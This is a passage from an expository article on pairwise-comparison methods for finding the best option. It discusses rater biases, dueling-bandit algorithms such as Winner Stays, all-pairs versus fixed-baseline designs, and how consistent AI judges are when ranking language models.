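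### Labels, positions and long sessions

People may also favour an option because they regard it as the current one. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this status-quo bias in 1988, after experiments in which people disproportionately chose whichever option the question presented as the status quo. Software that labels the favourite in a series of comparisons "current best" invites this bias for no benefit. Even without the label, a rater who recognises the favourite from the previous pair may treat it as the status quo.

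Recognition could also matter through the mere-exposure effect. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people come to prefer things simply because they have encountered them before. Alós-Ferrer and Granic suggest that this might account for part of any effect of choosing. A favourite is seen far more often than its challengers, so both effects would help it.

The side of the screen matters too if a rater has a habit of picking one side. Suppose the habit adds the equivalent of 0.4 to the utility of the option on the left. A favourite that always appears on the left will beat an equally good challenger 60% of the time. If the sides are random, each wins half the time, and the habit adds only a little noise. For example, if answer A would beat B 73% of the time without the habit, it wins 80% of the time on the left and 65% on the right, which averages about 72%.

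Chance can still put the favourite on the left several times in a row, so some researchers show each pair both ways round. In *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners*, Houben, Reinten and colleagues (2023) played 30 listeners all 45 pairs of ten settings in both orders, then repeated the whole set. In *Relating hearing loss and executive functions to hearing aid users' preference*, Neher (2014) had 60 hearing-aid users compare settings with two buttons and swapped the buttons' settings between rounds. Zylberberg and colleagues instead used their analysis to estimate each participant's bias towards the left or right along with the values of the snacks. This takes no extra questions, but it works only if each option appears on both sides often enough to separate the bias from the option's value.

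These precautions lengthen the session. Houben and colleagues' 180 comparisons took each listener about an hour and a half. Neher's participants completed four or five rounds over two visits, with five minutes of rest between rounds. Each round had 45 comparisons and took about 20 minutes. Neither study compared these sessions with shorter ones, so neither shows how much accuracy people lose as they tire.

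Tiredness is even harder to detect in a search that adapts to the answers. The remaining options grow more alike as the search goes on, so the hardest questions come when the rater has been working longest. If the answers become less consistent, the cause could be tiredness or the harder questions. Asking fewer questions reduces the problem, and for some purposes a few are enough. Houben and colleagues found that 15 comparisons, a twelfth of the full session, were enough to place a listener in one of three groups, which preferred weak, medium or strong noise reduction.

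### Near-ties are hard to answer

People are slower and less consistent when two options are close. In Zylberberg and colleagues' study, participants took longer to choose between snacks they had priced similarly. Two people left Houben and colleagues' experiment early because they could not hear a difference between the sounds.

Many algorithms nevertheless choose pairs of this kind, because the answers are hard to predict. An answer can be unpredictable because we don't know the rater's taste, or because the rater can hardly tell the options apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot that must learn how fast its owner wants it to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would divide the range in half, but few people could answer.

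Suppose half of all owners like fast robots and half like slow ones. Asked to choose between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, each owner picks the one nearer to their taste with probability 0.52. Asked about 2 and 8, they do so with probability 0.95. If we don't know an owner's taste, both answers to each question are equally likely, so our uncertainty about the answer is one bit. If we knew their taste, the uncertainty would be about 0.999 bits for the first question and 0.286 for the second. Subtracting these from one bit gives an information gain of about 0.001 bits for the hard question and 0.714 for the easy one, over 600 times as much.

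Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, a popular earlier measure that scores a question by how many possible preferences its answer should rule out. They proved that volume removal gives its highest score to a pair of identical options, even though the answer reveals nothing about the person's preferences. In simulations of four robot tasks, questions chosen by information gain revealed people's preferences faster than those chosen by volume removal.

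They then tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and with 12 people on a real robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in mixed order, and rated how easy each one was. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. The groups were small, and the other method has a known flaw. Simulated raters made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on random ones.

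Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. Each question carries a penalty, such as for the rater's time, and the software stops once no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. The designer has to express the rater's time in the same units as information, which leaves room for judgement.

### Letting people say they can't decide

A rater who sees no difference must guess if the only choices are A and B. We can add a third answer, "about equal", and extend the Bradley–Terry model to predict how often people will use it. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues use, an option wins only if the rater perceives its lead as exceeding some threshold δ:

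P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (u_A − u_B)))

The probability of B over A has the same form with the utilities swapped, and "about equal" takes what is left. With δ = 1, which they use in their simulations, the four answers about South Africa's president would give these results:

| Pair | Utility difference | A wins | Other wins | About equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against an equally good answer | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
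| A against B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| A against C | 2.20 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| A against D | 2.94 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

A reply of "about equal" is evidence that the two options have similar utilities. Someone who only wants a good option may be able to stop comparing the pair after a few such replies, instead of collecting hundreds of votes to find out which is slightly better. Allowing this answer also reduced the number of wrong choices in the simulations.

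People can also be undecided when the differences are large but point in opposite directions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call this conflict, as opposed to indifference. They examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three pairs of patients, deciding which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. For example, a choice might be between a patient who has a child and would gain ten years of life and one who has no dependants and would gain 20. Eighteen people showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, and eight showed them on at least two pairs.

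Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. Some simulated people tossed a coin, some followed the consideration they cared about most, and some favoured the patient most like themselves. The estimated importance of each consideration was wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these estimates were usually still good, losing on average no more than 2.6% of the utility at stake, but in the worst cases they lost between 17% and 39%.

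Letting people report indecision made learning much faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Discarding the undecided answers gave an even larger error, 0.34, because the remaining questions are no longer a fair sample. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference, so a single "cannot decide" button is enough.

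These results depend on people pressing the button only when they are undecided. Flanigan and Si warn that real raters may press it to avoid the effort of deciding, which their simulated raters never did. The advantage may also be smaller when pairs are chosen at random, since their software chose its questions to make good use of reports of indecision.

### Checking who is paying attention

Some raters guess even on easy questions. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each rater answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with some probability q and otherwise picks at random. If q is one half, the chance of choosing A over D falls from 0.95 to 0.72. Halving the utility difference, as in the repair Liu and colleagues describe, would lower it only to 0.81. Aczel and colleagues' model suits inattentive raters better,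 because they get easy questions wrong too.

Aczel and colleagues tested their method, which adjusts for rater quality, on comparisons of compressed images by unscreened raters. Their method correctly ranked the reference image first, while a standard Bradley–Terry model and an earlier method that also adjusts for rater quality did not. On the other datasets, all three methods agreed on the best option, so the adjustment mattered most when many raters were unreliable. In a king-of-the-hill search with one vote per contest, the adjustment would come too late, because a careless vote could already have eliminated the best option.

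Check pairs, which have a clear answer and are scattered through the session, can reveal careless raters earlier. If a session includes ten comparisons of A with D, an attentive rater will pick D, the worse option, about once every two sessions, while someone who guesses will pick it about five times per session. Clear pairs near the end also help distinguish tiredness from difficulty, because a rater who still answers them correctly is probably struggling only with the close pairs.

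Repeating an earlier pair is another common check, but its result depends on how close the options are. If an option wins with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is 0.91 for A against D, 0.61 for A against B and 0.50 for an exact tie. A rater who gives two different answers to a near-tie may have been paying full attention both times.

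## When does keeping the winner work well?

Keeping the winner works well on a fixed list of options if losers can return, a favourite's past wins protect it from an unlucky vote, and the goal is to find the best option rather than rank them all. The proofs come from research on the dueling-bandit problem, in which software chooses each pair using the answers to earlier ones. The word "bandit" comes from an older problem about a gambler choosing between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims added "dueling" in 2009, according to Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*.

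### Two ways to count the cost of a pair

Researchers score these methods by regret, the total penalty for showing people options other than the best. Weak regret is zero whenever the pair includes the best option, while strong regret is zero only if the best option fills both places. In the simplest version, every other pair adds a penalty of 1. In another version, the penalty is the lost utility. For example, if we show answers B and C about South Africa's president, the weak regret is 1, because B, the better of the two, is 1 below A. The strong regret is 1.6, the average of B's shortfall of 1 and C's of 2.2.

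*Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives examples of when weak and strong regret are appropriate. Weak regret suits a food-delivery app that suggests two restaurants, because the suggestion succeeds if either one is the customer's favourite. Strong regret suits a search engine that tests two ranking methods by mixing their results on one page, because users see all of the better method's results only if it fills both places.

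Whether total regret can stop growing depends on how regret is measured. Any method that performs well on every list with a Condorcet winner must keep checking the other options, and each check adds strong regret. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) proves that the total must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of questions. Only comparing the best option with itself adds no strong regret, and that comparison gives no information. With weak regret, a method can keep the best option in one place and test challengers in the other without adding regret, so the total can stop growing. A king-of-the-hill design works this way as soon as it has the right favourite.

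### How Winner Stays works

Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, counts each option's wins minus its losses and always shows the two options with the highest counts. It breaks ties in favor of options from the previous pair, and any remaining ties at random.

This rule produces a series of contests, which Chen and Frazier call iterations. The same two options are compared until one of their counters is one higher than the favourite's was at the start. So the favourite needs to get one vote ahead within the contest, while the challenger needs a lead of one more than the initial gap between the counters. The winner then meets an option that hasn't yet played in the current round. With N options, a round consists of N − 1 contests, and all the losers return in the next round.

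Here is a possible run with the four answers, in which the rater wrongly prefers B to A at the end of the first round:

| Round | Contest | Votes, in order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B against C | B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | B against D | D, B, B | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | B against A | B | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | B against A | A, A, A, B, A, A, A | 4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | A against C | A | 5 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
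| 2 | A against D | A | 6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If the search had ended after one round, B would have been the final choice. Instead, A returned in the second round, 4 points behind B, and needed a lead of five votes to beat B. A single vote for B at the start would have ended the contest, but A still had a 0.63 chance of winning. If A had lost, it would have returned in the third round with almost the same chance of beating B, even though it would have needed a lead of ten or eleven votes.

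Four of the 14 votes did not involve A, so the weak regret is 4. The strong regret is 14, because A never filled both places.

### Why a wrong favourite doesn't last

The analysis uses the gambler's-ruin problem, in which a gambler wins or loses one dollar at a time until they reach a target or run out of money. The challenger is like a gambler who starts with one dollar. It loses if it falls one vote behind and wins if it reaches the required lead.

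Suppose the challenger is better and wins each vote with probability p. Let x be the chance that a gambler with one dollar ever loses it, if there is no target. Either he loses it immediately, with probability 1 − p, or he wins a dollar and later loses both. Therefore

x = (1 − p) + p·x²

For p above one half, the solution we need is x = (1 − p)/p. If p = 0.75, x is 1/3, so a better challenger has at least a 2/3 chance of replacing the favourite, however large the favourite's counter. Once the challenger is a few votes ahead, it is unlikely to lose its whole lead.

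A larger counter mainly makes the contest longer. With p = 0.75, a contest with a better challenger lasts 6 votes on average if the challenger needs a lead of five and 66 if it needs a lead of 50, including contests the challenger loses. When the favourite is better, the contest lasts about two votes on average, and a challenger that needs a lead of five wins only 0.3% of the time.

An option that wins none of the first r rounds has a counter of −r, because it has lost one contest in each. More generally, every option except the winner of round r finishes that round at exactly −r. If the best option loses round r, its counter must therefore have fallen to −r, even though it rises with probability at least p at each vote. The chance of this is at most ((1 − p)/p)^r.

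The same limit applies to the chance that any contest after round r has a favourite worse than its challenger. With p = 0.75, the limit is 1/3 after one round, 1/9 after two and 1/27 after three. Chen and Frazier's lemma, as printed, applies the limit one round too early, to round r, but their proof supports the version given here. The slip does not affect their main theorems.

### How many votes does it take?

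Let's return to the ten options in random order, where the better of two options wins each vote with probability 0.75. After one round of Winner Stays, which takes about 24 votes on average, the best option is the favourite 67% of the time, whatever the order of entry. A single pass with one vote per contest finds the best option 28.5% of the time, and a single pass with five votes per contest takes 45 votes and finds it 58% of the time. A second round of Winner Stays raises the success rate to 89%, with a total of about 50 votes.

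The advantage is greater for longer lists. With 100 options, the first round takes about 370 votes, and the best option still wins it 67% of the time. A single pass with five votes per contest takes 495 votes and finds the best option 8.7% of the time. The single pass gives every contest the same number of votes, including the many that an established favourite wins easily. Winner Stays settles those quickly and uses more votes on contests where a better challenger is catching up.

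Chen and Frazier prove two limits on the expected number of questions that leave out the best option. The first requires a total order, meaning a ranking in which every option beats all those below it more than half the time:

2p³/(2p − 1)⁶ × N(ln N + 1) + N/(2p − 1)²

The second requires only a Condorcet winner, so there may be cycles among the other options:

pN²/(2p − 1)³ + N/(2p − 1)²

Here p is the lowest probability, across all pairs on the list, that the better option wins. Neither formula depends on the number of questions asked, so the total stays below the limit even if the search never ends.

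The first limit grows roughly as N log N, because each better challenger that takes over tends to have about half as many options above it as the previous favourite. If the other options form cycles, a challenger that beats the favourite may not have fewer options above it, and the number of contests with a worse favourite in a round can grow in proportion to N. For short lists, the constants matter more than these growth rates. With ten options and p = 0.75, the first limit is about 1,820 and the second is 640. The second limit also applies to lists with a total order, and is the lower of the two up to about 40 options.

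Both limits rise steeply when options are closely matched. Reducing p from 0.75 to 0.55 raises the second limit for ten options from 640 to 56,000. Even a near-tie between two poor options raises the limits this way, although it hardly delays the search for the best option.

In practice, Winner Stays can do much better than its theoretical limits. In a simulation with 50 options and p = 0.8, it found the best option after about 500 comparisons, whereas the first formula allows about 5,500 comparisons that don't include the best option. A rival method based on confidence intervals was still accumulating weak regret at an almost steady rate. Chen and Frazier also simulated the choices of 49 users among 100 Las Vegas restaurants, inferring their tastes from their Yelp reviews. Winner Stays again found the best option after about 500 comparisons.

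For strong regret, Chen and Frazier alternate rounds of Winner Stays with periods in which the latest winner fills both places. In their tests, this had lower regret than seven other algorithms, both on preferences between 16 kinds of sushi from a survey of 5,000 people and on comparisons of five search-ranking methods. Some kinds of sushi were almost tied, with one preferred to another by 51.2% to 48.8%, which is too close for the theorem to apply with the settings they used. All these tests simulated the answers from fixed probabilities, so they don't show how people respond to a favourite that keeps reappearing.

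### The best option is often the best opponent

Comparing each loser with a dominant favourite can be the quickest way to show that the loser is not the best, although these votes reveal little about the differences between the losers. Showing that D is worse than any one of A, B or C would rule it out. By Lee's rule, it takes about 13 votes to detect that D is worse than A, 19 for B and 84 for C.

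The Bradley–Terry model always has this property, because each other option trails the best one in utility by more than it trails anything else. A looser condition, strong stochastic transitivity, is enough. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A beats C by at least as large a margin as in either of the other two pairs. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, explain that under this condition, comparing each option with the best one takes essentially the fewest votes to identify the best. As in Lee's rule, the number of votes needed to rule out each other option grows with the inverse square of the best option's margin over it. However, we don't know in advance which option is best.

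Without strong stochastic transitivity, comparing options with the best one may be a slow way to rule them out. Suppose the best option beats each of 99 others with probability only 0.52, but each of those also loses to another of the 99 with probability 0.80. By Lee's rule, ruling out an option takes about 6,600 votes if it is compared with the best one, but only 29 if it is compared with the option most likely to beat it. Finding that opponent also takes votes, so the overall reduction in votes is smaller than the difference between these two figures.

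Saad, Carpentier and colleagues (2024), in *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits*, estimate when this extra search is worthwhile. They consider lists where the best option beats every other by the same margin, and every other option loses to its strongest opponent by a second margin. Comparing the losers with each other becomes worthwhile when the first margin divided by the second falls below about 1/√N. In the example, the ratio is 0.02/0.30 ≈ 0.07, which is below 1/√100 = 0.10, so the extra search is worthwhile.

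They also show that Winner Stays can be improved even when the best option is well ahead. Their method draws both options at random, giving successful ones a higher chance. If a trial draw picks the same option twice, the method redraws the second from more even probabilities, which gives weaker options more chances. The limit on its regret grows in proportion to N and depends on how far the best option is ahead of the others, but not on near-ties between losers. They prove that no method can improve on this growth rate in general.

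### Settling each contest before eliminating anyone

Sequential elimination removes losers permanently, but only after repeating each comparison until the evidence against them is strong. The Interleaved Filter, which Yue and colleagues proposed in 2012 and Hilgendorf describes, keeps a favourite and compares it with each remaining option in turn. It calculates a confidence interval for the favourite's chance of beating each option. If the whole interval is above one half, the method removes that option. If the whole interval is below one half, that option becomes the favourite, and the method discards all its estimates and starts again.

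A second version also removes every option that was behind the old favourite when it lost. If preferences are transitive, the new favourite would probably have beaten those options too. Removing them lowers the upper bound on regret by a factor of about log N. Both versions require very strong evidence. With ten options and 1,000 planned questions, each interval can miss the true probability at most once in 100,000 times.

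A favourite doesn't have to appear in every contest. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) uses a knockout tournament, where each round pairs the remaining options at random and removes half of them. Several people can judge different pairs at the same time, whereas in Winner Stays the next pair depends on the result of the current contest.

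Their method reduces the permitted error in each pair by a factor of 2^(1/3), about 1.26, from one round to the next. The votes needed per pair rise with the inverse square of this error, so they grow by about 59% each round, plus a smaller increase for extra confidence. Since the number of pairs halves, the total votes per round still fall. The whole tournament therefore needs votes in proportion to the number of options, and the permitted errors add up to no more than a chosen tolerance ε.

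The method guarantees an option that beats the best one with probability at least ½ − ε, not necessarily the best one itself, so it doesn't spend endless votes on near-ties. Even so, if ε is 0.05 and the permitted chance of failure is 5%, a pair in the first round may take up to about 20,600 votes. Clear pairs finish much sooner, and an option that wins every vote advances after 22. Because it can need so many votes, the method suits clicks on a website better than a panel of paid raters.

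The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity and that A's margin over C is no larger than A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both assumptions. *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017) drops the second. Finding a nearly best option still takes a number of comparisons proportional to N, but ranking all the options now takes a number proportional to N². So elimination is much better for picking a winner than for ordering the whole list.

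### What the guarantees leave out

Winner Stays has no stopping rule. Busa-Fekete and colleagues distinguish minimising regret from finding the best option quickly and reliably, where every question counts equally. For the second purpose, we can stop after r rounds with an error of at most ((1 − p)/p)^r, but only if we have some idea of p. Reducing the error below 1% takes five rounds if p is 0.75 and 23 if p is 0.55.

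The counters also don't rank the losers, since they all finish each round with the same score. In the example above, B, C and D all ended at −2. The individual votes contain some information about the losers' order, but the algorithm isn't designed to collect it.

The theorems also don't cover a search that keeps generating new options. With p = 0.75, a new option that is better than the favourite still has at least a 2/3 chance of replacing it. But the error shrinks from round to round only because every loser returns. If each new option gets a single contest, up to a third of the better ones are lost for good. No counter can help an option that the search never proposes, such as a better setting separated from the current favourite by worse ones.

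If there is no Condorcet winner, Winner Stays never settles on one option. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, each option loses to one of the others with probability 2/3. Whichever option is the favourite, the one that tends to beat it has at least an even chance of replacing it in every round. The contests also grow longer as the counters move apart. Cycles also cause problems for other algorithms that look for a Condorcet winner. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) describes one that collects evidence that each option loses to some other, which need not show which option beats the most others. Zoghi and colleagues designed two algorithms to find that option, one for short lists and one for long ones.

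The theorems also assume that each answer depends only on the two options shown. This is less plausible if one person casts all the votes in a 66-vote contest, because they would remember the pair, grow tired or become attached to the favourite.

If a rater's taste changes, a long record delays the switch to the new favorite. Suppose A has won 100 rounds against the other three answers, and the rater then starts to prefer B with probability 0.75. B needs a lead of 401 votes, and the contest takes about 530 votes on average.

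*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) presents a version of king-of-the-hill for changing preferences, called Beat the Winner Reset. Both options start each contest at zero, and the first to reach a target number of wins takes the contest. The loser joins the back of a queue. The target rises slowly while the favourite stays and drops to its starting value when the favourite loses. If the best option's smallest margin over any other is 0.25, the target starts at 11 wins. After the same 300 victories by A, the target would be 54, which B would reach after about 72 votes.

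When preferences don't change, the limit on this algorithm's weak regret is 20N ln N/Δ², where Δ is that smallest margin. This limit grows more slowly with N than Chen and Frazier's second limit, and near-ties between losers don't affect it. For ten options with a margin of 0.25, however, it is about 7,400, compared with 640 for Winner Stays, so it is the lower of the two only for much longer lists. The designer also needs Δ to set the targets but usually doesn't know it before the search begins.

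## What do all-pairs designs gain, and what do they cost?

An all-pairs design with n options requires n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten options form 45 pairs, 20 form 190 and 100 form 4,950. For *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022), Yan, Luo and colleagues paid just under 36 cents per judgment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. At that rate, judging each pair once would cost about $16 for ten options and nearly $1,800 for 100. Adding an option to a list of 100 creates 100 new pairs in an all-pairs design but only one in a fixed-baseline design.

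If one person has to judge every pair, time also limits how many pairs a study can include. Neher's hearing-aid users took about 20 minutes to make 45 comparisons. At that pace, 190 comparisons would take nearly an hour and a half.

An all-pairs design measures the differences between ordinary options more precisely, and it can reveal cycles. But it often uses more comparisons than necessary to find a single winner.

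### Every pair helps to measure every other

Suppose ten options are almost equal in utility and we can collect 450 judgments. Each judgment then provides the maximum information, 0.25. In a fixed-baseline design, we compare the baseline with each of the other nine options 50 times, so the variance of each estimated difference is 1/(50 × 0.25) = 0.08. We estimate the difference between two of the other options by subtracting one of these estimates from another, so their variances add to 0.16.

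An all-pairs design spreads the same 450 judgments over 45 pairs, with ten for each. The direct judgments of A and B alone would give a variance of 1/(10 × 0.25) = 0.40. But raters have also compared both A and B with each of the other eight options. An indirect comparison through C has two steps, each with a variance of 0.40, so its variance is 0.80. To combine independent estimates, we add the inverses of their variances:

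1/0.40 + 8 × (1/0.80) = 2.5 + 10 = 12.5

The variance of the combined estimate is 1/12.5 = 0.08. Four-fifths of the information about A and B comes from judgments of other pairs.

The all-pairs design measures every difference as precisely as the fixed-baseline design measures differences from the baseline. For n nearly equal options and N judgments, each estimated difference in the all-pairs design has variance 4(n − 1)/N. The fixed-baseline design doubles this variance for pairs that don't include the baseline, so the gain from comparing all pairs is never more than a factor of two, however long the list. If we only want to know which options are better than an existing product, we can use that product as the baseline and lose no precision.

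### A few opponents each are usually enough

The same calculation works for other comparison graphs. The table shows the average variance over all pairs when the options are nearly equal and the judgments are spread evenly over the lines.

| Comparison graph | 10 options, 450 judgments | 100 options, 4,950 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Complete web (all-pairs) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Star (fixed-baseline) | 0.14 | 0.16 |
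| Ring | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| Chain | 0.29 | 2.69 |

With ten options, a ring is nearly as good as a star. With 100, the ring's average variance is more than eight times the star's, because distant options in a ring are linked only through a long chain of comparisons.

Shah and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. They measure the worst-case total squared error of the estimated utilities. If the number of options doubles, a complete web or a star needs about four times as many judgments to keep this error the same, while a ring or a chain needs at least about eight times as many. In their simulations, the complete web and the star had the smallest errors.

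A graph can have many lines and still give imprecise comparisons. Suppose we divide 100 options into two groups of 50, compare all the pairs within each group, and link the groups by a single pair. This graph has 2,451 lines. If we spread 4,950 judgments evenly over them, the linking pair gets only about two, so its variance is about 2. Every comparison between the groups depends on that pair, so it is far less precise than in a star with 99 lines. An evaluator would have this problem after testing two batches of AI models separately and linking them by comparing one model from each.

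A graph without such a bottleneck can also do well with few lines. If each of 100 options is compared with ten others chosen at random, there are only 500 pairs. With about ten judgments per pair, the average variance is about 0.09, compared with 0.08 when every pair is compared. Shah and colleagues recommend such graphs when judgments are scarce, because covering every pair even once would take 4,950 judgments.

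### A single winner may not need every pair

Suppose there are three options and the better one wins each vote with probability 0.75. In a single king-of-the-hill pass, the best option must win twice if it enters first or second, and once if it enters last. Its chance of finishing on top is

(0.75² + 0.75² + 0.75) / 3 = 0.625

An all-pairs design takes three votes instead of two. The best option wins both of its contests with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. The three votes can also form a cycle, in which each option wins once. One direction of the cycle has probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.141 and the other 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.047, which makes 0.1875 in total. If we break the tie at random, the best option wins a third of the time, so its overall chance is

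0.5625 + 0.1875/3 = 0.625

The third vote has gained nothing.

With 100 options and one vote for each pair, the best option wins 74.25 contests on average and the second-best wins 73.75. Both beat each of the other 98 options with the same probability, so this half-win gap comes only from their direct contest. Random variation in the other contests is much larger than the gap, so the best option finishes ahead of the second-best only about 53% of the time. The direct vote alone would rank the two correctly 75% of the time.

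This example is unusually unfavorable to the all-pairs design. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best option beats weak options more often than the second-best does, so those comparisons also help to tell the top two apart, unless the weak option is so weak that both nearly always beat it.

### Fixed baselines and AI judges

Xu and colleagues compared the two designs by having a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, judge the answers of 20 models, including GPT-4-Turbo itself, which is AlpacaEval's usual baseline. They made each model the baseline in turn, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in any two rankings.

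They then ranked the models with an all-pairs design and measured how well each ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena, as the human-voted Arena was then called. The Spearman correlation compares the models' positions in two rankings, and the Kendall correlation, the tau described earlier, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Because AI judges tend to favour long answers, the researchers repeated the comparison with a correction for length.

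| Measure of agreement with Arena | Fixed baseline | All-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, without length correction | 81.4% | 85.4% |
| Spearman, with length correction | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Kendall, without length correction | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Kendall, with length correction | 82.1% | 86.3% |

The improvement is consistent but small. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a rise in the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3% means that 13 pairs were ordered differently than in Arena's ranking, down from 17. Correcting for length made a much larger difference, reducing the number of such pairs from 35 to 17 even with the fixed baseline. The all-pairs design also required comparing 190 pairs of models instead of 19, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

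An evaluator who can't compare every pair can still choose the baseline carefully. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that middling models make the most informative baselines. They also report that the choice of baseline affects a ranking about as much as the choice of judge, and they advise against using a shared baseline for three models or fewer. With three models, comparing all the pairs takes only one more comparison than using one of them as the baseline.

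### Do AI judges have circular preferences?

A fixed-baseline design can't reveal a cycle because its comparisons form a star, which has no closed loops. An all-pairs design tests every group of three options for cycles, and 20 models form 1,140 such groups.

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% of prompts when it judged three models of clearly different quality, and on 8.5% when it judged three similar models. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts for every group of models they examined. Most of these cases involved near-ties, such as when a judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C. When the researchers stopped treating near-ties as ties, the rate fell below 3% for both judges.

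The inconsistencies largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and found no cycles among the 20 models. When they instead used one judgment in a random order, a cycle appeared. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

Although there were no outright cycles, the rankings depended on the baseline because the sizes of the wins were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Differences of this size can change the order of models that are close in strength.

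Asking the judge to reason before answering made it less sensitive to the order of the answers. But for three similar models, it also raised the number of prompts with inconsistent preferences from 23 to 47, not counting near-ties. Both judges are several years old, so current models may behave differently.

### Swiss pairing looks for close rivals

The variance calculations above are for nearly equal options. When options differ widely, an all-pairs design uses many judgments on pairs with predictable results. For the four answers about South Africa's president, one-sixth of the judgments would be between A and D, and A wins that comparison 95% of the time.

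If we instead divide N judgments equally among the neighbouring pairs, A–B, B–C and C–D, the variance of the difference between neighbours is about 15.3/N on average, compared with 19.5/N in the all-pairs design. The all-pairs design would need about 28% more judgments to measure these differences equally well. It measures the difference between A and D more precisely, with a variance of 31/N instead of 46/N, but we hardly need that precision to see that A is better.

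We don't know in advance which options are neighbours, so a Swiss design pairs options with similar scores to try to find them. Xu and colleagues use this idea to add models to a ranking one at a time. They first compare the new model with a random one from the ranking. They then estimate the new model's utility from the results and pair the new model with whichever model has the closest estimated utility, excluding those it has already been compared with. They repeat this step until the new model has been compared with about log₂ M others, where M is the number of models already in the ranking.

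The twentieth model therefore meets five opponents instead of 19. Ranking all 20 models takes 65 comparisons between models instead of 190, and ranking 100 would take 567 instead of 4,950. In tests on random subsets of the 20 models, the shortcut's rankings agreed with Arena's almost exactly as well as those from the full all-pairs design, and better than those from the fixed baseline. These tests did not include the correction for length, which had reduced the all-pairs design's advantage.

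Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report even larger savings, but only in simulations. They gave 100 options random utilities and measured the correlation between the true and estimated values. An all-pairs design reached about 0.96 with 4,950 comparisons. They report that their best method, Swiss InfoGain, did better with a ninth as many. Instead of pairing options with similar scores, it chooses pairs by p(1 − p), their approximation to information gain. An ordinary Swiss design also beat random pairing when there were few comparisons.

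It is unclear how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain needs. The reported figure is about 550 in the first experiment, but fewer than 2,500 on average in the second. With 2,500, the method would save about half of the comparisons in an all-pairs design, rather than the eight-ninths it would save with 550. The higher figure matches the paper's claims that the method is 83% and 86% more efficient than its rivals, which correspond to 2,500 comparisons against 15,000 and 17,500.

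Another reason for caution is that the formula for choosing pairs, as printed, uses the options' true utilities, which nobody knows when asking real people. If the simulation also used them, the method relied on information that would be unavailable in practice.

In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) ran a separate test of Swiss pairing. They simulated listening tests with 8, 16 and 32 sounds, and reversed between 10% and 40% of the answers at random to represent mistakes. The Swiss design estimated the utilities well with 16 or more sounds, but their own method, Sort-MST, usually gave the most accurate rankings. In each round, Sort-MST favours pairs of sounds with similar ratings and ensures that the chosen pairs connect all the sounds, which prevents the bottleneck described earlier.

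Webb and Picinali also tested Hybrid-MST, which uses a statistical model of the utilities to calculate the expected information from each pair. It generally gave the most reliable utility estimates. But when the answers were very noisy, the Swiss design and Sort-MST could do better, perhaps because the noise made the calculation less accurate. The researchers had not yet tested any of these methods with listeners.

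### Finding the best of 100 on a budget

In Webb and Picinali's simulations, repeated knockout tournaments were no better than random pairing, and sometimes worse. A knockout eliminates half of the options after one contest each, so it provides little information about their order. The results are very different when the goal is to find a single winner.

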